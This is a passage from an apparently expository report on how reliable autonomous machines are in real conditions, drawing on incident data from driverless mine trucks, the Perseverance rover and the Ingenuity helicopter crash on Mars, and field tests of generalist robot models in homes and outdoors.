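| Contact with another machine | 231 | 66 |
| Linked to road conditions | 55 | 233 |

Injuries almost disappeared, mainly because the trucks had no drivers. Most injuries in manned trucks were to drivers' backs, shoulders and necks. Contact with other machines fell by about 70%, which fits BHP's statement that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collisions than its mines with manned trucks.

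Incidents linked to road conditions, though, were about four times as frequent with driverless trucks as with manned ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick wrote that nobody knew whether driverless trucks lose traction more often. These rates suggest they did at this mine. Part of the gap may come from recording, because the system can detect every departure from a lane, whereas a driver who slides a metre and recovers may not report it. Most of the driverless hours also came in the later years, when the weather may have been different.

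The driverless trucks were therefore probably much safer for people overall and worse on slippery roads. The total of 866 hides both effects.

### What the counts leave out

When Pascoe and colleagues first searched the mine's health and safety records, many driverless incidents were missing because staff had classed them as financial. A truck's slide could have killed someone in a passing vehicle, though it is understandable that staff classed it as financial when nobody was in the cab. The researchers also heard of some incidents that they could not find in the database.

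The regulator's list is far more selective. It has 53 summaries for the whole state over 11 years, while this one mine recorded 432 driverless incidents in five years. The summaries are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often, and even the proportions of each incident type may be misleading.

Definitions matter here as much as they did for intervention logs. Rio Tinto reports 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its manned ones. Jimblebar's rate of 866 is about 3,000 times the driverless figure, but it covers everything from collisions to sudden stops. The tenfold difference between Rio Tinto's sites is more meaningful, although Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that most of the driverless sites are in Australia and may differ from the manned ones in other ways.

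These figures are not enough to determine whether driverless trucks kill fewer people. The Jimblebar study lists no deaths among its driverless incidents, but by the $3/n$ rule, half a million hours without a death rules out only death rates above about six per million hours. The public notices can also be hard to classify. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) reports that a worker died in July 2026 in a collision between a light vehicle and a haul truck. The inspectorate did not specify in its opening summary whether the truck had a driver.

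### Operating limits in place of a better truck

Mines deal with wet roads mainly by restricting when and how the trucks drive. They lower the speed on wet stretches, stop the fleet in heavy rain and control how much water goes on the roads. In a manned truck, the driver sees the rain, slows down and warns other drivers by radio. Driverless trucks have traction control but can't detect that a road is wet, so people have to set their speed limits.

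Halving a truck's speed cuts its stopping distance to a quarter, so the 113 m slide in the earlier example would become 28 m. But it also reduces the number of loads the truck delivers. If a round trip takes 30 minutes, including 20 minutes of driving, halving the speed lengthens the trip to 50 minutes and cuts deliveries by 40%.

A speed limit can cause a truck to slide. In the early days at Jimblebar, a truck that reached a 20 km/h zone at 60 km/h slowed down immediately. Pascoe and colleagues link six incidents to these zones. On a slippery road, the trucks need to slow gradually before they reach the zone.

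Too little watering leaves dust in the air, but too much makes the road slippery. The July 2017 slide happened on an overwatered ramp. Caterpillar has since supplied a driverless water truck to Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri mine, with a system that links the truck, tank and spraying equipment. More consistent watering could reduce slides, but the company's announcement is not evidence that it has.

Some mines write their limits down as trigger action response plans, which specify a condition, what to do when it occurs and who is responsible. WorkSafe WA's *Hazard of lightning strikes on haul trucks* (2026) recommends such plans for lightning, with a monitoring system and set distances for each level of alert. Lightning can make a truck's tyre explode up to 24 hours after the strike and throw debris as far as 300 m. Between 2017 and 2025, the regulator received reports of five strikes on haul trucks,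 two of which made a tyre explode. One of those two trucks, struck in January 2018, was driverless, and the explosion damaged its empty cab. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that automation may have prevented a serious injury.

A limit protects the trucks only if someone notices in time that conditions have crossed it. At Jimblebar in 2019, nobody reduced the speed before the truck slid. Controllers can't see or feel the road, so they depend on reports from people in the pit. Companies are moving many controllers to offices far from the mine. One controller told Pascoe that each controller looked after about 25 trucks on average, and another researcher saw controllers work for up to six hours without a break.

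Divided attention can lead to accidents. In New South Wales in 2019, a trainee was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers and looking for a fault on one of them when another reversed into an excavator and kept driving into it for several seconds. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

None of the incident rates account for the working time lost when trucks are parked. Suppose a mine parks its 50 trucks for 150 hours of heavy rain a year. It loses 7,500 truck hours, or 1.7% of the year, which is probably worthwhile if it prevents a collision. But a mine in a wetter place, with the same software and parking rule, might have to park its trucks for 1,500 hours. Its incident rate per hour driven could be just as low, so the trucks would look equally robust on that measure. A buyer would also need to know how many hours the trucks spent parked, and why.

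### Fleets in 2026

The latest figures are mostly about scale. *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (The Construction Index, November 2026) relayed a statement by Epiroc and Hancock Iron Ore that 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill mine in Western Australia had moved more than 500 million tonnes. If an average load is 200 tonnes, that is about 2.5 million loads. This is strong evidence that driverless haulage works as a routine business at a site maintained for it. It doesn't show how often people had to help or how many hours the trucks lost to rain.

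Mines in very cold places would be a better test of robustness under distribution shift, since most of the incident records come from a hot, dry region. The Huaneng Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia, where winters are severe, runs 100 battery-electric trucks without cabs, according to Pitts. A person can't climb into one of these trucks and drive it away if it gets stranded. A winter's log of stoppages and recoveries from Yimin would be better evidence of robustness to cold than records from another 500 million tonnes at Roy Hill.

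## Mission records and accident investigations from Mars

Unlike Yimin's cabless trucks, a robot stranded on Mars can't be towed. Its engineers have to diagnose every fault from *telemetry*, the data a machine sends back about its condition, and fix what they can by radio. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the agency's Mars rovers, publishes detailed accounts of this work, including the failures. These accounts cover years of use in which nobody could replace a worn part.

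The operating hours are few, though. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that the rover Perseverance drove 42.3 km between its landing in February 2021 and 11 December 2025. The driving times in their table add up to about 467 hours over 1,710 *sols* (Martian days), or 16 minutes per sol. By the $3/n$ rule, that many hours without a failure that ended the driving would support a claim of only 156 hours between such failures. Up to 60 engineers have also looked after the rover's driving, arm and sampling equipment, which is more attention than any farm could afford.

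Mars is easier for robots than a farm in that its environment varies less. Nothing grows there, and it doesn't rain. Kunze and colleagues rated environmental variability as low for space robots and high for field robots. In JPL's accounts, trouble mostly came when a machine moved onto a new kind of ground or when its parts wore out.

### How the Ingenuity helicopter measured its motion

Perseverance carried a small helicopter, Ingenuity, to Mars. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), engineers designed it to make up to five test flights in 30 days. It made 72 in almost three years and flew for just over two hours in total.

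In NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, Håvard Grip, chief pilot of the Ingenuity helicopter, explained how it navigated. The software added up readings from an inertial unit to estimate position, speed and tilt, and the controls responded to this estimate 500 times a second. Because the estimate drifted, a camera pointing straight down also took 30 pictures a second. For each picture, the software read the timestamp, predicted where features from earlier pictures should now appear, and used the difference between their predicted and actual positions to correct the estimate.

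Once the software has allowed for the helicopter's own rotation, the geometry is simple. From a height $h$, features on the ground sweep past at an angular speed $\omega$, and the horizontal speed is

$$v \approx h\,\omega.$$

At a height of 12 m, ground features that move across the camera's view at 10 degrees per second imply a speed of about 2.1 m/s. The method needs features to track and an accurate height estimate, which a slope can throw off. JPL designed it for flat, pebbly ground, and the intended flights were short, at about 90 seconds according to *Towards Robust Monocular Visual Odometry for Flying Robots on Planetary Missions* (2021).

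Flight 6 on 22 May 2021, the first beyond the planned five, exposed a different weakness. About 54 seconds into the flight, the system lost one image, and every later image had the wrong timestamp. If the timestamps were off by one frame, a thirtieth of a second, the ground would have appeared 13 cm out of place at 4 m/s. The software kept correcting errors that did not exist, and the helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees.

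It still landed within about 5 m of its target. Grip credits two design decisions, neither of which required anyone to foresee this fault. The engineers had given the control system a wide stability margin, so it could tolerate large errors, including errors in timing. They had also programmed it to ignore the camera during the last part of every descent, which stopped the swinging before touchdown.

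### Three flights over bare sand

By late 2023, Ingenuity had reached a region of steep sand ripples with few rocks. On Flight 70, on 22 December, it crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless ground it had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). Travis Brown, the helicopter's chief engineer, told SpaceNews that the navigation system had begun to struggle on that flight, though no more than it had on some earlier ones. On Flight 71, the navigation trouble triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity touched down at a horizontal speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times what its designers had allowed for, then bounced and ploughed through the sand. It did not appear damaged.

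The team planned a short vertical hop for 18 January 2024 to check Ingenuity's systems and photograph its surroundings. The helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered and took pictures. It began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the camera software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

During those last 12 seconds, the inertial unit had to do most of the work. If its estimate of the helicopter's tilt is wrong by an angle $\theta$, the software mistakes a small part of gravity for sideways acceleration, and after a time $t$ the estimated speed is off by

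$$\Delta v = g\,t\sin\theta.$$

Gravity on Mars is 3.7 m/s², so a one-degree error in estimated tilt produces a velocity error of about 0.8 m/s after 12 seconds, more than the 0.5 m/s the landing gear was designed to take. This is only an illustration, because the published accounts do not break down the real error. But it suggests why ignoring the camera at the end of a descent, which had helped on Flight 6, did not help on Flight 72. The inertial unit can work without the camera for a few seconds if it starts from a good estimate, but here it probably started from a poor one.

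JPL considers the following sequence most likely. The helicopter hit the slope of a ripple while moving quickly sideways, and the impact made it pitch and roll. The sudden change of angle bent the spinning blades beyond their design limits, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The unbalanced rotor then shook so hard that it tore off the rest of one blade, and the demand for power cut off communications.

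The main cause is better established than the details of the landing. JPL blamed the featureless ground within a week of the crash and reached the same conclusion in the full investigation eleven months later, adding that steep local slopes may have contributed. The team first thought the blades broke by hitting the ground, but later changed its mind. Grip told SpaceNews that fatigue, or hidden damage from Flight 71, could have made them break just before touchdown. In that case, a helicopter with new blades might have survived the same navigation error.

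### What the earlier flights had tested

Most of Ingenuity's first 71 flights were over rocky ground, so they provided little evidence about flying over sand. None of them crashed, which would limit the chance of a crash on the next flight to about 4% only if all the flights were alike. Flights 70 and 71 were over sand, and both had warning signs. Ingenuity landed at five times the intended speed on Flight 71, but a log that recorded only whether it survived would list that flight as a success.

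The vertical hop after the emergency landing required Ingenuity to take off from and land on the kind of ground its camera had just failed to handle, so it was less cautious than a flight that covers no distance might seem. Ingenuity could not leave the sand without flying. The team could have stopped flying it altogether, but it had already flown more than 30 times as far as planned, and another flight was a reasonable risk. That does not change whether the helicopter was fragile over bare sand, in Boxan and colleagues' sense.

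The investigators recommended navigation that works over ground with few features, and more robust handling of telemetry when something goes wrong. The helicopter's battery, sensors and electronics, including an ordinary mobile-phone processor, were still working in December 2024.

### How Perseverance chooses a path

Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so engineers can't steer a rover live. They send a plan, usually for one Martian day, and on most drives the rover works out the details itself. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes how Perseverance uses stereo cameras to build a height map of the ground ahead, then ranks many possible paths towards its goal and checks them in order for safety.

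The rover can't steer while it is rolling, so each path consists of a turn on the spot followed by two arcs. *MLNav* (2022) gives the standard numbers as 14 turns, 11 first arcs and 11 second arcs, each arc 3 m long. That makes

$$14 \times 11 \times 11 = 1694$$

paths, which reach about 6 m ahead.

The safety check estimates whether the rover's body and suspension would clear the ground along a path. Its designers allowed it to reject a safe path, which wastes some time, but not to accept an unsafe one, according to *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018). If no path passes, the rover stops and reports a fault. Earlier rovers did this too, and operators on Earth would learn of the fault the next day, according to *Proposing new path-planning metrics for operating rovers on Mars*.

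This arrangement also offers a fairly safe way to add machine learning. In the 2020 study, learned rules only sort the candidate paths, and the old safety check must still approve the top one. If the learned rules do badly on unfamiliar ground, the rover wastes time checking poor paths, but the safety standard stays the same. *MLNav* reports that in simulated difficult terrain, learned sorting shortened the rover's detours by 20% and reduced safety checks by 25%.

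A height map gives the shape of the ground, but *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that shape does not reveal how much the wheels will slip or how far soft soil will give way. The paper proposes adding a learned estimate of both to the existing system rather than replacing it.

### What "90% autonomous" includes

NASA (2026) announced that on 11 October 2026, Perseverance became the farthest-driven vehicle on another world. Its total was 45.22 km, more than 90% of it credited to its self-driving system, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). For the older rovers Spirit and Opportunity, the self-driven share was about 5%.

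The 90% uses a broad definition of self-driving. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, split the first 30 km into driving modes:

| What the rover did | Share of distance |
|---|---|
| Mapped the ground and steered around hazards | 75% |
| Mapped the ground and stopped at hazards | 1% |
| Mapped the ground but followed the path from Earth regardless | 15% |
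| Measured its movement by camera, without mapping | 8% |
| Drove without using its cameras | 1% |

The first three rows add up to 91%, but in the third the rover made a map that had no effect on where it went. Perseverance therefore chose its own path over about three-quarters of the distance, and Maimone and colleagues give almost the same share for December 2025. That is still far more than 5%. On its longest drive, on 19 June 2025, the rover covered 412 m and chose its own path for 403 m.

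Even in this mode, people set the goal and can mark areas the rover must avoid. Glare also limits autonomous driving because it spoils the pictures from the navigation cameras, so Perseverance stops by mid-afternoon if it is heading towards the Sun.

The rover set some of its early records on easy ground. NASA noted that its records for the longest drive in one day (348 m) and the longest without human review (700 m) were both set on the fairly flat crater floor. It later crossed a boulder field, which surprised some of its planners.

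### Ground that fooled the planners

People who knew the rover well often misjudged which ground would be hard. Before the rover reached the boulders, they had expected the self-driving system to struggle in an area with more rocks than any so far, but that area turned out to be fairly simple. In March 2024, the rover entered ground where the system could not find a path that passed its safety checks, because the settings that had worked for three years were too conservative for that terrain.

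For the next two months, Perseverance drove only as far as its human planners could see that the ground was safe. The stops worked as intended, but this caution shortened the average drive by about two-thirds, from 130 m in self-driving mode to 43 m over 35 drives. The difficulty lasted until planners found an earlier way down into a flat river valley.

That autumn, the opposite mistake occurred on a slope called Summerland Trail. The team had judged it simple to climb because it was only moderately steep, at 15 to 20 degrees, and looked like ground that Perseverance and its predecessor Curiosity had both crossed. The soil turned out to be much looser. *Slip* is the share of the wheels' motion that does not move the rover forward. If the wheels roll a distance $w$ and the rover advances by $d$, the slip is

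$$s = 1 - \frac{d}{w}.$$

At 50% slip, half of the wheels' motion is wasted. Drives on Summerland Trail repeatedly stopped because slip exceeded the limit, even after the team raised that limit. Planners then noticed rocks poking out on the northern side of the hill and guessed that the ground there would be firmer. They got the rover across by driving it sideways along the slope, backwards, and sometimes both at once, and it reached the top after about three weeks.

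At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees, so the rover advanced less than 60 cm for every 10 m of wheel motion. The team gave up on the bedrock it had hoped to study and drove elsewhere.

Camera images can also be misleading about rocks. In August 2023, after more than 20 km without a steering fault, Perseverance had three within four sols. Verma and colleagues concluded that in two of them, the wheels had pushed against mostly buried rocks. A height map shows only the exposed top of such a rock, so it doesn't indicate that the rock won't move.

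### Stopping when unsure

Ten months after Ingenuity's crash, Perseverance also reached ground with few visual features. Its camera-based odometry, called *visual odometry*, had worked in 99.83% of attempts over the mission. But along one 75 m stretch near the top of the crater rim, it failed 34 times, or 42% of all its failures up to December 2025.

Those figures imply 81 failures in total, 47 of them over the other 42.2 km. That is about one failure every 900 m, compared with one every 2.2 m on the bland stretch, where the rate was about 400 times higher. If the rover took measurements as often on the bland stretch as elsewhere, about 40% of its measurements there failed. As in the snow of the Quebec forest, the average success rate did not predict performance where the camera had little to track.

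The rover did not crash, because it could stop. The failures ended its drives on the first two days, which gave the engineers time to study the pictures and decide what to do. Ingenuity was in the air when it lost track of the ground, so it had to land within seconds, using a speed estimate that had just become unreliable. A rule to stop when estimates are unreliable protects a robot only if stopping is safe and the robot can detect the problem.

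For the third drive, planners suspended the usual rule and let the rover continue after a failed measurement, provided that one succeeded at least every 20 m. They chose that distance because the ground had been firm on the previous days and, according to its mechanical specifications, the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 m without advancing. Visual odometry kept failing for the first 26 m, then recovered when the ground became more varied. The planners had fresh evidence about the ground and a limit on how wrong they could be, unlike the mine technician who trusts an outdated model over a truck's sensors.

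The number of stops is a poor measure of how often the rover fails. Verma and colleagues note that every self-driving session is expected to end with a "fault" when its time runs out, and that when the rover fails to find a path, it has usually been correct in refusing to drive over an obstacle.

### Repairing brakes by radio

JPL's engineers designed Perseverance to travel up to 20 km and tested its wheel and steering motors for twice that distance. By December 2025, the rover had passed 40 km. NASA had asked for at least another decade of work, with up to 100 km of driving in total, so the team tested the motors again on Earth, and they passed at the equivalent of 150 km. During the same effort, the team also found that the rover on Mars was using its brakes much more than the engineers had assumed. Testing a part for one and a half or two times the planned distance allows for more of the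 same use, but it may not be enough if the robot uses the part differently from the test.

The team had already stopped driving for roughly two weeks to find out why brakes were closing too early. If a wheel jams against a rock while steering, its brake should close only once the motor has slowed down. Closing sooner can grind the brake's teeth and damage the motor. This had happened four times, including three times on one motor within 156 sols. JPL allows each motor five such events over the whole mission.

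It traced the problem to a change from Curiosity's design. Perseverance has half as many circuits for operating brakes but only a quarter fewer brakes, so pairs of brakes share a circuit. When one motor jammed, its brake could not close until the other motor had stopped, and in the meantime the jammed motor sprang backwards. Curiosity had recorded only three early closures in 2,531 sols, but that was weak evidence about a rover with different wiring.

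The team could not rewire the rover, so it changed nine software settings to make a high motor current trigger a gentler stop before the jam was declared. Later drives confirmed that this worked. After Summerland Trail, however, the steering motors began to show high-current faults on easy ground. Maimone and colleagues traced these to the earlier change, which had left the software unable to register small motor movements between uses. The team fixed the faults by changing the settings again.

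Perseverance also has a commercial processor, originally installed to communicate with Ingenuity. It runs image-processing programs more than 20 times as fast as the rover's main computers, and JPL wanted to use it for *global localization*, in which the rover finds its position on a map made from orbit. This would correct the drift in the rover's odometry and allow longer drives. But repeated runs on identical data gave answers that differed by fractions of a millimetre because of failing memory. Tests found at least 46 cells that could not reliably hold a value, and heat made them worse.

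The differences were harmless in themselves, and a team that checked only whether the answers were accurate enough would have missed them. The engineers wrote software to avoid the bad cells and made the rover repeat each calculation until two answers agreed to within about 10 cm. In the first full use on Mars, on 2 February 2026, one attempt failed because of a memory error and the next two matched. Repeating the calculation is a good defence against random memory faults, but it would not catch a mistake in the map or the matching method, which could produce the same wrong answer twice.

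These repairs depended on both a radio link and a full-size test rover that JPL keeps on Earth. JPL engineers used the test rover to measure how long the brakes actually took to close, then raised the waiting time from 110 to 250 milliseconds. A farmer with a faulty weeding robot has no second robot for experiments, though the manufacturer might.

### Two drives planned by a generative model

People normally plan a rover's route by marking *waypoints*, usually no more than 100 m apart, on images of the ground. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives planned instead by Claude, a generative AI from Anthropic that can interpret images as well as text. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 m on 8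 December 2025 and 246 m two days later.

Before sending the commands, engineers tested whether they were compatible with the rover's software by running them through a virtual copy of the rover and checking more than 500,000 variables. This kind of test is less able to detect loose soil on a slope that looks harmless. Human planners found such a slope on Summerland Trail.

JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover's onboard system also considering alternative paths between waypoints. This division of labour makes sense because the best pictures from orbit have a resolution of about 25 cm, too coarse to show many of the rocks a wheel could hit. With the work divided this way, the drives test the model's route planning but not its ability to drive.

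Two successful drives are too few to measure reliability. If the drives were independent, the chance of failure per drive could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. The actual chance is presumably much lower because of the checks, but the two drives provide little evidence of that. JPL's announcement also doesn't compare the routes with those human planners would have drawn. A useful next test would have the model plan routes over ground the rover has already crossed, including Summerland Trail and the terrain the self-driving system could not handle in 2024, and count how often it recognized the trouble.

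### Judging from the machines that lasted

Ingenuity and Perseverance are famous partly because they outlasted their planned missions. A mission that fails early produces less telemetry and fewer papers about driving, and a robot that crashes on landing produces none. Estimates of Mars robots' reliability based on the longest records will therefore be too high.

Spirit and Opportunity show how large this bias can be. Both rovers were built to the same design and landed in 2004, but Opportunity drove 45.16 km and Spirit only 7.7 km. Spirit got stuck for good in soft sand in 2009, while Opportunity kept going until a dust storm cut off its solar power in 2018. The pair averaged 26 km, so someone who knew only Opportunity's distance would overestimate the average by about 70%. Two rovers are too few to tell how much of the sixfold difference came from the ground, the operators' decisions or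 luck.

Dust probably also ended the mission of China's solar-powered rover Zhurong, which went into hibernation in May 2022 and did not wake up. Curiosity and Perseverance run on nuclear power instead of solar panels, so their long missions are not evidence that a solar-powered robot would survive the same storms.

The ground in the record is selected too. Planners study each region from orbit to find a route the rover can manage, and they went somewhere else when the slip at Midtoya was too high. The 45 km that Perseverance has driven therefore lie mostly on ground that experts had judged passable. For a robot that has to work in whatever field its customer has, the list of places where Perseverance stopped is more informative than the distance it drove.

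## Tests of generalist robot models outside the laboratory

Perseverance, like most of the robots described so far, runs software that engineers built for one machine and one kind of work. A *generalist robot model* is a single neural network, trained on data from many robots and many tasks, that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers of these models claim that this breadth makes them robust in new places. In the formal definition's terms, a wider training distribution $P$ should mean that the robot meets fewer conditions unlike any in its training data.

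Tests from 2025 and 2026 support this claim for unfamiliar rooms and objects. But as of December 2026, no published test shows a generalist robot model working outdoors for months.

### From camera images to movements

The most common kind is the *vision-language-action model*. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it on recordings of robots at work. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one from the company Physical Intelligence. At time $t$ its input is $o_t$, the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, together with an instruction $\ell$. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

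$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\right].$$

Here $a_{t:t+H}$ is a short sequence of actions. This is imitation learning, so the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues described can affect it.

When someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen, the network first produces a smaller step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements for that step. It sends target positions to the arms and target speeds to the wheels 50 times a second. No separate program plans the path or checks for collisions, whereas on Perseverance an independent safety check must approve each path the rover plans itself.

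The model's training data included only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other types of robot and captioned pictures from the web.

### Homes that were absent from the training data

Black and colleagues tested the model in three real homes that were not in its training data, with ten trials per task in each home. The tasks, such as putting dishes in the sink, took two to five minutes. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that moved half the dishes in every trial would score about 50% without ever finishing the task.

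An experiment in mock homes gives better evidence that the variety of training locations matters. Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on household recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, but gave each version the same number of distinct examples. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The 104-location version did about as well in the unfamiliar test homes as a version whose training data included them.

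A version trained only on data from the 104 locations did much worse than the full model, which also used data from other sources. Physical Intelligence also reports that when the instruction named an unfamiliar kind of object, the full model picked the correct object 94% of the time. A version trained without recordings from stationary robots in many other places did so 33% of the time.

The largest test in unfamiliar homes came in September 2026, when Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, as its chief executive Adcock (2026) announced. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Figure compared two versions of its model. Both learned three chores from recordings made elsewhere, but only one had first been trained on Index, Figure's large collection of data on human behaviour.

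| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | all 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 |
| Folding towels | all four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 |
| Making a bed | pillows and duvet in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels in a heap or messed up the bed, with no fixed arrangement. The toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind and that the new model matched the success rate its predecessor had achieved at a single site after training on that site's data.

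The 30 homes contributed an average of 14 trials each. The margin of error on the 56% would be about 5 percentage points if all 420 trials were independent, and about 18 if every trial in a home had the same outcome. The 48-point gap between the two versions is too large to be chance in either case, which is strong evidence that broad training helps in new homes.

The all-or-nothing scoring also understates how well the robot handled individual toys. If each toy had the same independent chance of reaching the basket, a 40% chance of tidying all 14 toys would mean about a 94% chance per toy.

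Figure's test covered many homes but spent little time in each. The rules allowed one minute per toy, three minutes per towel and four minutes per bed. Even if all 420 trials had used their full allowance, they would have taken about 72 hours, or less than two and a half hours per home. That is long enough for a robot to encounter unfamiliar furniture, but too short for parts such as wrist joints to wear out.

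A general-purpose AI model can also direct a robot without learning its movements. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a humanoid's ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The system gathered coffee bags and threw away spoiled milk in a kitchen that was new to it. The demonstrations show that this can work, but not how often it does.

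### Blind comparisons at seven universities

When developers test their own model, they also choose the tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead spread the evaluation over seven academic institutions, all with the same type of robot arm. In each session, an evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran two models in turn without knowing which they were. The evaluator restored the scene as closely as possible between runs, then recorded which model did better.

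Such preferences can be turned into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each robot model a strength $\theta$ and sets the chance that A beats B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}.$$

A model that leads another by one point wins about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended the formula to account for differences in task difficulty.

RoboArena's evaluators collected 612 blind comparisons among seven models, testing two at a time. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five models on every task, for 4,284 runs in total. The ranking from the blind comparisons was closer to the ranking from all the runs than was the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the blind comparisons and the full set of runs used the same scenes and tasks, while the conventional test used different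 ones.

The models performed well across different viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds. They were much less reliable with tools, cloth, precise alignment and multi-step instructions. These difficulties come from the task itself, so an unfamiliar room is only part of the problem. A ranking doesn't measure how reliable a model is, since the best of seven could still fail most of the time.

Simulated tests are cheaper, and *MESA* (2026) found that its simulated ranking broadly agreed with RoboArena's. However, developers first had to retrain the models on simulated data, because the versions trained on real recordings succeeded too rarely in the simulator to be ranked. Even broad training on real scenes did not carry over to simulated ones.

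### Changing one condition at a time

RoboArena's evaluators changed the room, the objects and the light together, so their results can't show which change caused a failure. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on robot-arm tasks in a simulator, which resets every scene exactly, and varied seven conditions separately. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark has 10,030 variants, which each model attempts once after training only on the unaltered demonstrations.

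The table gives success rates for two of the original models and for two newer ones, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026). With nothing changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97% of the time and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, 94%.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | π0 (2025) | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (May 2026) | *ΔWAM* (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 60% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
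| Starting pose of the arm | 37% | 7% | 66% | 96% |
| Wording of the instruction | 82% | 61% | 80% | 91% |
| Lighting | 86% | 80% | 98% | 87% |
| Background | 92% | 79% | 93% | 94% |
| Objects added or moved | 77% | 70% | 82% | 58% |

Progress since 2025 has been large but uneven. The starting pose was one of the worst weaknesses and is now a minor one in the best new result, but even the best model in the *ΔWAM* comparison fails in about a quarter of trials when the camera is moved. The overall success rate of 87.8% that *ΔWAM* reports is doubtful. With the mix of variants listed in *DIVA*, the category rates in the table could give at most 83%, even if the model had succeeded with every noisy image, though *ΔWAM* may have used a different mix.

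Some of the apparent robustness to rewording arose because the instruction had little effect on what OpenVLA-OFT did. When Fei and colleagues replaced the instruction with a blank, the model did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot usually still went for the soup.

A second camera on the robot's wrist better explains the robustness to lighting, because models that had one could rely on its close-up view. With the main camera blacked out, three of these models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials.

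The sensitivity to camera position seems to contradict RoboArena, where models handled many viewpoints. The last stage of training probably explains the difference. RoboArena's models had learned from varied real scenes, while the simulated demonstrations used a fixed camera. If this explanation is right, π0's result suggests that broad early training offers limited protection once developers specialize a model on narrow data. A farmer who adapts a generalist model with recordings from one week in June might lose some of its original robustness.

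Exact failure rates go out of date quickly. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra ranked above all 40 public robot models on RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, with a success rate of only 22%. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reported that the best system had reached 84% by 24 October.

### Streets, trails and forest roads

*Navigation foundation models* apply the same idea to driving or walking. A network trained on many environments and robots chooses a route from camera images, often using a single ordinary camera and no detailed map. *SidewalkBench* (2026), which compared nine of these models, describes earlier trials on city pavements as rather limited in scale.

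The recent outdoor trials are small too. *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* (2026) tested four outdoor tasks, with ten trials each: following a pavement, and finding a statue, a tree and a car of a given colour. The evaluators did not reposition the robot or help it recover during a trial, though each method could replan three times. Colliding or losing sight of the goal counted as a failure. Ten successes in ten trials would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

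*WildOS* (2026) tested a robot off-road and among buildings. Its developers trained the part that picks out directions worth exploring on only 350 labelled images, and used an existing general vision model for the rest. In one urban run, the robot found the road blocked, turned round and reached its goal through an alley. The developers had not retrained the system for that site, which was a real change from the rougher ground of most of their earlier tests. However, the evidence consists of individual runs and does not include a failure rate.

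The trial closest to the Quebec forest study is *TRACE* (2026), in which a vision-language model guided a wheeled robot through a forest in northern Sweden. The robot followed a forest road where tall grass hid parts of the tyre tracks in one experiment, and a winding hiking trail between rocks in the other. The system navigates by traces of earlier traffic, many of which fresh snow would cover, but neither experiment took place in snow.

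Like the five *PIVOT* trials, these tests are evidence that a broadly trained model can recognize usable ground in places it has not been. They provide little evidence of whether it would do so on the same trail year-round.

### The longest deployments

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) is a February survey of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI. The longest use of household-type robots it describes is by Loki Robotics, which says its cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months. People steered the robots remotely through many unusual situations, and the survey doesn't specify how much of the work a generalist model did.

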